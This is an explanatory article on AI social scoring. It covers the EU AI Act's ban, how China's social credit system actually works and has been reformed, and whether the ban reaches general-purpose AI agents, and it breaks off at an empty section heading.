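# Prohibitions on AI social scoring and whether they would constrain more capable systems

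## What is social scoring?

Social scoring means evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with consequences for how others treat them. The result, a social score, can be a number, a place in a ranking or a label such as "less trustworthy". Since 2 February 2025 the European Union has banned some forms of social scoring under Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the EU ban). Other forms of rating people remain legal and are common among lenders, insurers, employers and benefit offices.

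A bank deciding on a loan looks at whether the applicant has repaid earlier debts, estimates the chance of repayment this time, and then sets an interest rate or refuses the loan. The European Commission considers this legal, so long as the bank uses relevant financial data and follows consumer law. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines), a non-binding account of how the Commission reads the Act's bans, give an invented example of a practice it considers illegal. A municipality uses an AI system to score the trustworthiness of its residents. Their scores fall if they return library books late, leave rubbish out on the wrong day, pay local taxes late or do too little volunteering. Residents with low scores are blacklisted, lose public benefits and come under closer surveillance.

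### The parts of a scoring practice

The bank and the city follow the same steps. Each collects data, forms a judgement from it, expresses the judgement as a score, and uses the score to make a decision that affects a person.

The bank uses records of debts and payments, while the city pools records from its library, waste service and tax office. Data can come from the person, surveillance, third parties or inference, and the European Commission accordingly distinguishes known, inferred and predicted characteristics. Known characteristics are inputs that someone can usually verify, such as the date a book was returned. Inferred characteristics, such as "careless", are conclusions drawn from other information, usually by an AI system. Predicted characteristics are estimates based on patterns, and some will be wrong.

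*Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) describes how credit scores are made. The makers assemble a database of past borrowers, with details such as credit history, type of employment and marital status. They divide the borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not, and look for the combination of characteristics that best predicts who repays. They weight each characteristic by how well it correlates with repayment. A new applicant is then scored on their own characteristics, on the assumption that people will behave as similar people did before.

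The bank can test that assumption because every loan ends in repayment or default. No comparable outcome shows the city whether a resident was trustworthy, so the system's designers choose how much weight to give a late library book.

Organisations usually turn a score into a decision by setting a threshold, such as a minimum score for getting a loan. The organisation that decides may have bought the score from another, and an official may review the file before the decision is made. The European Commission distinguishes unfavourable treatment, which only has to be worse than what others get (such as an extra inspection), from detrimental treatment, which harms the person.

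Social scoring does not require AI. In the United States, shop and bank staff at first judged borrowers' trustworthiness themselves, according to *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014). In 1956 Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised a three-digit credit score, which today runs from 300 to 850. Machine learning has since let scorers use far more variables, many of them records of behaviour from phones, computers and other connected devices.

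Genicot also argues that "social" describes how a score is used, not the score itself. The same figure can be lawful in one setting and a prohibited social score in another. If that is right, judging whether a practice is acceptable requires examining the decision made with the score and the effect of that decision, as well as the software.

### Why trustworthiness is worth scoring

Anyone who lends money, lets a flat or hires a carer has to rely on a person whose future conduct they cannot know. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, divide trustworthiness into commitment, which means not letting others down through bad faith or carelessness, and competence, which means not letting them down through ineptitude. Knowing how trustworthy a stranger is would help in almost any dealing with them, and a single score could in principle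 serve lenders, landlords and employers.

Supporters of scoring also argue that it is fairer, because a formula applies the same rule to everybody, while a loan officer has moods and prejudices. The European Commission itself accepts that scoring with AI can encourage good behaviour and make services safer and more efficient.

A general score, however, works only if trustworthiness is a single trait that affects how a person behaves in every part of life. People who forget to return library books may never miss a rent payment. A scorer has to assume less when the question is narrower, and the bank's question is very narrow.

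### What people object to

The objection most specific to social scoring is that it punishes people in one part of life for what they did in another. A library can reasonably fine a late borrower or suspend their card. If the borrower loses a housing benefit for the same lateness, the penalty is unrelated to the failing and far more serious.

The usual theoretical account of what is wrong with social scoring is contextual integrity, the idea that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", distinct areas of social life that each have their own principles for distributing goods. She concluded that public surveillance that violates the norms of a setting is a form of injustice, and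 "even tyranny".

On this account, privacy means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum's later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), lists five things that a full description of a flow must specify: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (the "transmission principle"). Building owners expect tenants to disclose their finances, and this doesn't violate the tenants' privacy. A friend who tells others the details of someone's troubled marriage does break a norm, even though those details were never secret from the friend. When the city's library records move to the benefits office, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the terms change. Residents gave the library their details to borrow books, and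 the benefits office now uses them to judge character.

A score's accuracy does not settle whether it is acceptable to use. Citron and Pasquale mention a credit card company that rated customers as worse risks because they had paid for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs with their cards. People in counselling may well default more often, since separations are expensive, but one can accept that correlation and still hold that a lender should not use it.

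One difficulty with contextual integrity is deciding where a context ends. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing about the first draft of the EU ban, asked whether welfare payments and credit card records belong to the same context because both involve flows of money. If so, a welfare office could score claimants by their shopping, which it could not do if the context covered only dealings with public authorities. They expected the draft's test for unrelated contexts to be hard to apply, and the final law keeps a version of it.

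The other difficulty is inference. Nissenbaum describes a chain in which analysts derive higher-order data from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms for the lower-order data are sufficient for the higher-order data. Mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare GPS coordinates are at the bottom of the chain. They have no evident meaning, so no social norm covers them. A finding that someone is unreliable is near the top. The person never disclosed it to anyone, and it has no original setting whose norms could apply to it.

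The remaining objections apply to the bank as well as the city. The most familiar is opacity. Credit scorers treat their methods as trade secrets. FICO and the credit bureaus, which keep files on borrowers, published the relative weight of some broad categories, but Citron and Pasquale pointed out that a borrower still could not learn whether using 25% of a credit limit was better or worse than using 15%. People who cannot see how their score was calculated have little chance of contesting it.

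Credit scores can also be wrong. In a study of 500,000 files that Citron and Pasquale cite, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. They take this as evidence that a good part of the scoring is arbitrary. Some of the gap may instead come from the bureaus holding different records on the same person, which would be a fault in the data rather than the formula. Either way, the price of a loan depends partly on which bureau the lender happens to use.

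Errors and bad outcomes also affect some groups more than others. If discrimination makes it harder for some people to pay their bills, their late payments enter the next model as neutral facts about their reliability. In 1970, before modern AI, the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a statistical system that used medical certificates and details such as the parents' occupation to identify infants at risk. A flag could lead to compulsory referral to special education. Genicot recounts that the poorest families were more likely to have their children flagged, and that criticism of the system helped bring about a 1978 French law against judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone. Such cases show that scores can inherit bias, but not that scores are more biased than the officials and loan officers whose judgement they replaced. That comparison has to be made case by case.

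The last objection is that scoring pressures people to conform. A credit score pushes borrowers to pay on time, which their loan contracts already require, but a score that ties benefits to volunteering pushes residents to do something that is supposed to be voluntary. Opacity makes the pressure worse, because people who don't know what counts have reason to be careful about everything. Citron and Pasquale report the case of a homeowner who allegedly lost 40 points on his credit score after he asked for proof of who owned his mortgage, as campaigners had urged. This is a single anecdote from a blog, but people who read it may decide not to ask for such proof themselves.

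Some of these objections lead to procedural safeguards rather than a ban. Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems and individuals to have a real opportunity to challenge decisions. The EU has adopted rules of that kind for many scoring systems and prohibited the worst uses.

### How the subject reached European lawmakers

The prohibition owes much to fear of China, whose government announced a social credit system in 2014. The system is a collection of records, blacklists, rewards and ratings meant to promote trustworthy conduct. Western reports often presented it as a means of controlling every citizen, and Western concern about mass scoring grew largely out of these reports, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. Later reporting corrected that picture in important respects. In June 2019 the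 EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body with members from companies such as Google and IBM, recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, as Engadget reported in *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019). The Commission included a ban in its draft AI Act in April 2021, at first only for trustworthiness scores by or for public authorities. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the intention that June, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), and lawmakers later extended the ban to private companies. "China uses it to control individuals," Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, said of social scoring in 2023, as quoted by Genicot.

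### Who is who under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role, and *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines most of the terms. Suppose a software company sells the bank its scoring program. The company is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own program is both. The loan officer who follows the bank's procedures is neither. A person who uses an AI system only for personal, non-professional purposes is also not a deployer.

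In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. Automated scoring of individuals is usually profiling, but most profiling is not banned as social scoring.

A high-risk system is one that the Act allows under strict duties, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Systems for credit scoring and for deciding on public benefits are high-risk. A high-risk system is still illegal if its use meets all the conditions of the EU ban.

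A general-purpose AI system is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve many purposes, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions. An agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, for instance by searching the web or sending messages. Article 3 does not define agents separately, but *Regulating AI Agents*, a paper from March 2026, counts the social scoring ban among the Act's rules on fair decisions.

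### A judgement on request

The bank and the city each have a literal scoring system, a program that rates people using chosen inputs and a fixed form of output. A general-purpose agent can rate people without such a program. A landlord can give it an applicant's name and ask whether to trust this person with a flat. The agent can search for old posts, court notices and reviews, and answer in a paragraph. All the parts of a scoring practice may be present, even though no one designed them for that purpose. The agent gathers the data only when the landlord asks, the judgement comes from a model that its provider built for other things, and the score may be only a phrase such as "I would be cautious".

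Do rules written for scoring systems also bind a general assistant that can form a judgement of anyone on request? The European Commission considers that the Act's bans apply to every AI system, including general-purpose ones. It expects deployers not to use these systems for banned practices, and providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also concedes that a provider may not know the context in which a customer uses a general system. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw a related problem with ordinary scoring software: vendors would blame users for bad outcomes, users would say that the score did not determine their decisions, and no one would clearly be liable. With an agent, there may not even be a stored score to argue about.

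## What does China's social credit system do?

China's social credit system records whether people, companies and public bodies obey the law and keep their contracts. It does not give every citizen a score, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS that draws on some 2,500 national, provincial and city documents, found that the original plan never included one. The system is shaped by 47 institutions, sometimes with conflicting aims.

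Media reports still describe a single score. Nesterenko (2026), in *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки*, a piece for a Ukrainian broadcaster, describes one giant database of camera footage, bank transactions and online behaviour used to rate every citizen around the clock. In this account, people lose points for jaywalking, long gaming sessions or careless comments, and those with low ratings can no longer buy train tickets.

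Most of these elements have some basis, but they come from different sources. The ticket bans are real and apply to people who defy court judgments. City officials considered using data on jaywalking and video gaming but dropped both ideas. The cameras belong to domestic security programmes such as Skynet and Sharp Eyes, which MERICS considers much more invasive than social credit and subject to far fewer limits. The best-known score comes from a private company, Alibaba. The Chinese state does watch its citizens closely, but mostly by means other than social credit.

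### From bank credit to the 2014 outline

The system began as an attempt to build ordinary credit ratings. In the early 1990s many people and small firms in rural China had no documented financial history for lenders to assess. Government bodies drafted the first blueprints for a wider system in 2007. From 2011 its aims grew to cover food safety scandals, pollution, breaches of labour law and corruption, which many Chinese people saw as symptoms of a "low trust" society.

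In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020). The system covers individuals, companies, social organisations and government bodies, but not Communist Party organisations. Its main purpose became enforcing existing laws. Previously, a firm that sold unsafe food in one province could move to another and start again. The system was supposed to link offences to offenders across provinces by giving every person and company a permanent identification number and having agencies share their records.

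The outline left open what "credit" means. Official documents use terms ranging from financial creditworthiness to general honesty and integrity, and local governments used this vagueness to pursue their own priorities. Ningbo, for instance, allowed its environmental department to blacklist companies for any violation it "believes" belongs on the list.

### The courts' list of defaulters

For individuals, social credit is largely about unpaid debts. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court opened an online blacklist of people and company representatives who refuse to comply with court rulings. According to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), the court publishes each listed person's name and partly obscured identity card number, hoping that exposure will make them pay, and transport authorities and financial institutions help to stop them buying airline tickets, high-speed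 rail tickets and luxury goods. Other rules bar listed people from the civil service and from founding financial companies. In the 28 cities that Beijing chose as models for the system, these defaulters made up 70 to 90% of all blacklistings.

The number of people on the list fell by 5.2% in 2025, after falling for the first time in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The report gives no total. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, called the trend a "positive signal" that enforcement and the social credit system were having an effect.

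The share of civil judgments that losing parties carried out on their own rose by 2.7 percentage points, which gives that reading some support. But the court also describes a more lenient practice, in which judges do not list debtors who have no assets and can give a grace period to those who are willing and likely to be able to pay. Part of the fall may therefore come from courts listing fewer people rather than from people behaving better.

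Refusing to comply with a court judgment can also lead to prison. In 2025 Chinese courts closed 10.5 million enforcement cases but convicted only 4,461 people of this offence. One of them, a debtor named Gu from Jiangsu province, had bought air and rail tickets despite the ban, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. His case suggests that a determined debtor can evade the restrictions for some time.

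### Blacklists and joint punishment

Courts, cities and central ministries all keep blacklists. Many of the model cities operated well over 20 different blacklists and "red lists", which reward good conduct, and the ministries keep lists for fields such as tax and food safety. The system's most distinctive feature is joint punishment, in which agencies agree in memoranda that each will add its own sanctions after a listing. In the past, the agency that caught an offender imposed its own sanction. The Chinese leadership stated the principle behind joint punishment as "once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". If a company is listed for severe untrustworthiness, its legal representatives and the staff directly responsible can also be punished.

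This part of the system is closest to the cross-context penalties that the EU ban addresses, and it has produced cases that fit the stereotype. Some public schools refused to admit children whose parents were on the defaulter list. Officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask, and Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. A company that had failed to pay a fine of 600 yuan (less than 100 dollars) ended up on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions.

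MERICS compiled local data for the 28 model cities and counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Nationally, 1.1% of companies were on a blacklist in 2019, slightly fewer than the year before. The authorities rely on deterrence, and state media report individual punishments at length.

The word "everywhere" was also an exaggeration. Only 10 to 25% of the records on various sector blacklists reached the central social credit databases. One foreign company had a serious offence recorded on one government platform and a clean record on another. Poor data sharing protected some offenders, but it also meant that a person or company could have a bad record somewhere without knowing it.

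### City scoring schemes

Scores like those in the European Commission's imagined city come from local experiments. Since 2014, 43 pilot cities have launched social credit projects, and some of them gave residents points. Early plans were ambitious. Suzhou wanted to work with gaming platforms to lower heavy video gamers' "Osmanthus" scores, but never did. Weihai officials decided to leave jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees out of the city's scores.

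The city scoring schemes that remained by 2021 worked more like an airline's loyalty programme. Residents chose whether to take part, and those with high scores received small perks. The central authorities, wary of overreach and public resistance, had banned punishments for low scores, so residents could lose nothing more than a perk. Each city set its own criteria and calculated scores mainly from digitised administrative documents. A few cities agreed to convert each other's scores, but residents generally couldn't use their points in other cities.

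After three years of development, few people had activated an account: about 210,000 in Xiamen (roughly 5% of the population), 60,000 in Wuhu (1.5%) and 1.87 million in Hangzhou (15%). Even fewer used their accounts regularly.

City scoring continues. In 2025 the central leadership explicitly allowed local governments to rate individuals, but only to guide rewards, and it forbade them to use private information or information unrelated to credit. A city that cut benefits for low scorers, as the Commission's imagined city does, would violate this instruction.

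### Company ratings

Companies have always been the system's main target, and they do receive grades. According to an April 2026 account by CMS, an international law firm, tax authorities grade companies A, B, M, C or D, while customs authorities use three classes. The tax grade depends on factors such as declarations, payments, invoices and audit results. A good grade can bring faster approvals and easier access to loans and land, while a poor one brings more inspections and slower permits. The same rules apply to foreign companies registered in China.

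Here too there is no overall score yet, but the government is moving towards one. In March 2026 the State Council's General Office issued a plan, which the law professor Backer (2026) published in translation as *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Government departments will evaluate how well companies comply with the law, normally on a scale from A to D and at least once a year. Credit agencies and industry associations will evaluate the risk that companies default in their market dealings. The government intends to merge the two gradually into a "unified comprehensive evaluation system".

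Under the plan, each industry's regulator has to include the general government grade in its own rating. A company with a D in the general evaluation cannot receive an A in its industry, so trouble in one field would affect its standing in another. Companies may therefore eventually have something like the mythical single score. But departments must publish their evaluation rules and may not use grades to reduce public services to which a company has a legal right. Local governments must also drop ratings they invented without following national industry rules, and regulators must finish this clean-up by the end of 2026.

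The agencies' separate ratings and lists continue in the meantime. The State Taxation Administration reported in 2026 that the number of creditworthy businesses was rising and that more companies were repairing their records (China Daily, *Market entities' credit performance up*, 2026). The market regulator rewrote the rules for its blacklist of serious offenders, effective 15 July (LexisNexis, *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities*, 2026).

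### Sesame Credit and other private schemes

Alibaba, the e-commerce and payments company, runs Sesame Credit, a trust rating for consumers. The rating became so common in China that many people mistake it for the government system, and MERICS regards this confusion as a major source of the single-score myth. The government originally expected the big technology companies to take part in social credit, since they know a lot about individual behaviour, but later excluded them because it feared side effects and a backlash. The companies instead built their own schemes, which give trusted customers preferential treatment. Several large Chinese companies also won contracts to build the government's data platforms.

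The line between public and private has since blurred. The leadership's 2025 measures encourage platforms to use their big data to reward trustworthy people and companies. They also tell officials to share public credit information with platforms and guide them towards jointly restricting dishonest traders. Sesame Credit is still not a state score, but a government record could affect how a private company treats someone, and the official rules on punishments bind private organisations much less than they bind public agencies.

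### The reforms since 2020

By 2020 the central government was worried that "credit" could mean anything, and it began to limit what agencies could punish. Guidance from the State Council that December distinguished levels of untrustworthy conduct. Conduct now counted as severely untrustworthy only if it seriously violated the law and also involved a major threat to health and safety, disruption of the market or a failure to perform national defence obligations. The guidance also standardised how agencies must tell people they have been listed and how a listing ends.

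A national list of permitted punishments followed. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, had already set out 14 measures in the NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021). The NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), a later edition, keeps that number and sorts the measures into three classes:

- measures that reduce someone's rights or add to their duties, such as bans on entering an industry, holding certain posts, spending, leaving the country or attending some schools;
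- administrative measures such as closer inspection, or exclusion from awards, subsidies and preferential policies;
- measures that private organisations take on their own account, such as stricter lending.

Public agencies may not go beyond the list when they reduce people's rights, unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. Each entry names the offence, the legal basis and the responsible authority. Apart from the word "credit", much of the list resembles ordinary regulatory law, and many entries are professional sanctions that would be familiar in most countries. For example, people with convictions for sexual abuse may not work with children, and a celebrity penalised for endorsing a product in a false advertisement may not endorse anything for a set period.

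A companion document, the NDRC's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), limits the information public agencies may enter in credit records to 13 categories, including court judgments, administrative decisions and the performance of contracts. GMT8 Press's *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reports that new editions of both documents have replaced the 2025 ones and will apply for two years, again with 14 measures and 13 categories.

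The broadest recent statement of policy is a set of 23 measures that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2025. The Development and Reform Commission of Yuzhong District, Chongqing, reproduces the full Chinese text in *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026), a notice to local offices. Under the policy, any measure that reduces someone's rights must be based on a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. The Central Committee and the State Council warn against the spread and abuse of credit measures, but they also expand the system. They add blacklists for the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts, and credit records for professionals such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and domestic workers. Government departments that break their promises are to lose access to funds and awards.

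These reforms restrict who may punish and on what basis. They do less to restrict what the rules may contain, because a province or city can still pass a regulation that allows an extra punishment.

A national law was supposed to settle such questions. The NDRC published a draft for comment on 14 November 2022. The draft would regulate the collection and storage of credit information and allow fines for officials who break the rules. CMS considers it largely internal guidance for the authorities and had seen no news of it by April 2026. NPC Observer's tracking page for the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. Xinhua's May summary, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), names main bills on matters such as social assistance, health care security and childcare.

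Cities are legislating in the meantime. The Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a city regulation that the north-eastern province of Liaoning approved in July, defines social credit as the state of meeting one's legal and contractual obligations, which is much narrower than being a good citizen.

### How a bad record ends

Since 1 April 2026, national rules have governed "credit repair", the removal of negative records from public view. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* sets out three levels of seriousness.

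| Level | Typical triggers | Time on public display |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, listing as seriously dishonest | 1 to 3 years |
| General | Large fines, confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Minor | Warnings, small fines | Up to 3 months, or none |

A company can apply for removal once the minimum period has passed, if it has corrected the conduct, met all its obligations and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It applies through the government website Credit China, which passes the application to the authority that made the original decision. That authority has to reply within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. When the maximum period ends, the record is removed automatically. A company that submits false documents gets a new entry, which stays up for three years.

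This addresses an older complaint that serious offenders could stay on a list indefinitely. Challenging a record that was wrong in the first place is harder. If a company objects through Credit China, the review covers only errors such as omissions or expired entries. To have the substance reviewed, the company must go to the authority that made the decision.

### How much of it is automated?

In 2021 MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring systems. Officials gathered much of the information by hand, often using Excel sheets or the messaging app WeChat. Some cities published their records as news items or images. Authorities claimed to hold 50 billion pieces of data nationwide, but the model cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. People, not algorithms, made the important decisions, and a 2021 revision of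 the Administrative Penalties Law called for human evaluation of digitally collected evidence.

By April 2025 the national platform had grown to more than 80.7 billion records on 180 million business entities, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). That year the courts opened a unified online platform for tracing hidden assets, and they now work with more than ten agencies to find defaulters and their property.

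There is much less evidence that AI is used to judge anyone's trustworthiness. Neither the 23 measures of 2025 nor the twelve points of the 2026 plan for companies mention AI, though the 2025 measures do mention big data and blockchain. Backer nevertheless expects technology, including some automated decision-making, to drive data gathering, scoring and the administrative response. The Supreme People's Court is developing AI to assist judges but insists that only judges can be responsible for a ruling.

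IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. Lin argues that social rating systems turn what people do online and offline into scores and use them to predict behaviour. AI could help agencies assess risks better and work faster, but Lin warns that without strict rules on data, the same systems could turn from risk management into behavioural surveillance. One of the study's examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find people on low incomes and get welfare to them. This use is benign, but the linked databases could also be used to find people to punish.

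The obstacles in 2021 were largely technical, such as incompatible formats and records stored only as images. Current AI models can read both. If China still does not automate judgements about its citizens, it will increasingly be because the authorities have chosen not to.

### Does it work, and do people want it?

Most published figures measure activity rather than effects. Xinhua reports that by February 2025 financial institutions had lent 37.3 trillion yuan (about 5.2 trillion dollars), including 9.4 trillion yuan in credit loans, through a national platform that gives banks credit information on small firms. The official who presented the figures said the platform had significantly eased small firms' shortage of capital. Some of those firms would presumably have found loans anyway, and the total does not show how many. Similarly, the shrinking defaulter list does not show how much of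 the decline would have happened without the system. Testing whether social credit makes people more reliable would require comparing debtors or firms under its pressure with similar ones that were not.

MERICS cites a survey by China Youth Daily's Social Investigation Centre in which 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. People with this fear can still support the system, since they may want swindlers blacklisted but worry about being listed by mistake. The low take-up of city scores may reflect distrust, or people may ignore the scores because the perks are small.

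### The government's case and its critics

The Chinese government presents social credit as economic policy. The opening sentence of the 23 measures calls it a foundational institution of the market economy, and the stated goals are a unified national market, fair competition and "high-quality development". Officials argue that honest firms suffer when dishonest ones escape punishment, and that banks lend more readily to small firms whose records they can see. The 2022 draft law also has the moral aims of raising "the entire society's awareness of creditworthiness" and promoting "core socialist values".

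Critics object to how the authorities use the social credit system, but few dispute that China has a problem with unpaid court judgments and unsafe products. Chinese media criticised several pandemic blacklistings as arbitrary and unrelated to credit. Chinese legal professionals have called for fewer joint punishments of citizens and better protection against abuse. Lin objects to opacity, discrimination and surveillance, and the study adds that a rating may seem to leave a person's legal rights untouched while changing how hospitals, lenders and welfare programmes treat them.

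Foreign scholars have emphasised how far the system in practice differs from the plan. *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation at Leiden University, traces the system to a perceived moral crisis and the Party's belief in technology as a tool of government. It shows how competing bureaucracies and local experiments fragmented the system. Interesse notes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that the 2025 measures prohibit the illegal processing and sale of personal data, but leaves open whether China can build a "high-trust society" without compromising civil liberties.

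MERICS objects that social credit enforces whatever the law is, and Chinese law includes censorship and restrictions on civil society. Better procedures would not remove this objection, because an official who blacklists someone for breaking a censorship rule may be following every reform.

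## What does the EU AI Act prohibit?

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act prohibits supplying or using an AI system that scores people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to at least one of two kinds of worse treatment. The first is worse treatment in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from. The second is worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

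The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change this wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The law added two neighbouring bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material.

### From the 2021 draft to the final text

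Even before the Commission drafted the AI Act, there was disagreement over whether the EU should ban any uses of AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that members of the EU's expert group on AI described industry pressure that led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations.

The April 2021 draft covered only "trustworthiness" scores by or for public authorities, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that it would work. It did not define trustworthiness, and as they understood the word, a great many scoring practices would qualify. They also saw no clear reason to exempt private companies. Firms control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and losing access to those can harm a person as much as losing a state service.

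They thought the draft would probably make it illegal for a public body to run an automated check of job applicants' social media, because an applicant's online life is a different context from the job. But it was unclear whether LinkedIn would also be liable if it ranked freelancers for all its customers and a public body used the ranking. They concluded that lawmakers had "some work to do to make this provision clearly applicable to anything".

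In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to widen the ban to every type of social scoring. They warned that social scoring by AI "can lead to discrimination and is against the EU fundamental values", as FPF quotes them, and pointed out that social media and cloud companies also have enough data to score people. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, extended the ban to private bodies in its negotiating position of December 2022. The European Parliament did the same in June 2023.

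The final text applies to companies as well as public authorities, and it covers "inferred" characteristics in addition to the draft's "known or predicted" ones. It also drops the word "trustworthiness", so a provider cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its product measures fraud risk or employability instead. But the text no longer specifies what a score has to measure, so the limits of the ban depend almost entirely on where the data came from and what people do with the score.

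### The status of the Guidelines

The European Commission published its Guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. In that version, the chapter on social scoring begins at paragraph 146, and paragraphs 149 to 172 set out the conditions of the ban. All the official language versions followed on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates their formal adoption to the same month. In December 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the new image bans, which will "complement" the existing Guidelines, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. They do not replace the chapter on social scoring.

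Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Until it rules on a case, the Commission's interpretation is the best available guide to how authorities will apply the ban.

The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Most member states that took part in the first review saw no need to change it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Their main reason was that hardly anyone had experience applying the bans yet, so their answer is weak evidence of whether the social scoring ban is well drafted.

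### Supplying or using an AI system

The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or for one's own purposes. The Act does not define "use". The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the Commission takes it to include any use or deployment after the system has been placed on the market or put into service.

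A company can break the law by selling scoring software, even if no customer has used it to score anyone yet. The European Commission holds providers and deployers accountable "each within their respective responsibilities". That wording does not settle how much a provider must do about customers who misuse its product.

Lawmakers answered that question in the Act itself for the new bans on sexual images. Selling a system is illegal if making such images is its intended purpose. It is also illegal if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers wrote no such test for social scoring, although one would have helped settle how that ban applies to general-purpose agents.

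The system must also count as AI. Article 3, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In the Commission Guidelines' hypothetical example, a municipality uses AI to score its residents' trustworthiness. A real city might instead use software that applies a formula written by its officials, such as deducting two points for every late library book. Such software arguably infers nothing and would then fall outside the ban, even if it affected residents with low scores in the same way.

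### Evaluating or classifying people

Evaluating someone means making some kind of judgement about them. Classification is broader, and the European Commission considers that it can include sorting people by age, sex or height without judging them. Either can satisfy this condition if the system assigns people scores. The Commission also treats profiling as a form of evaluation, and cites the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on German credit scores in support.

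The condition covers individuals and groups of individuals but not, in principle, companies. The municipality meets it because its system labels some residents "less trustworthy".

### "Over a certain period of time"

This phrase has two possible readings. The scoring might have to continue over time, as with a score that rises and falls with a person's conduct. Or the data might have to cover a period of time, even if the system produces a score only once.

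The European Commission takes the second view. It requires data that cover a period of time, and says the assessment should not be limited to a one-off rating with data "from a very specific individual context". On this reading, a single assessment of someone's conduct over ten years can qualify. The Commission sets no minimum period and wants authorities to consider all the circumstances, so that scorers cannot use this condition to get around the ban.

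In its example, a migration authority uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp. The condition is satisfied if the system analyses data from a period of time to judge whether particular migrants are likely to abscond.

A defendant could still argue for the first reading, because the words "over a certain period of time" follow "evaluation or classification" in the Act, which doesn't mention data until later. The data protection authorities objected in 2021 that the phrase narrowed the ban. This argument would not help the municipality, because it collects records of overdue books, misplaced rubbish and late taxes over months or years and would probably update its scores.

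### Behaviour and characteristics

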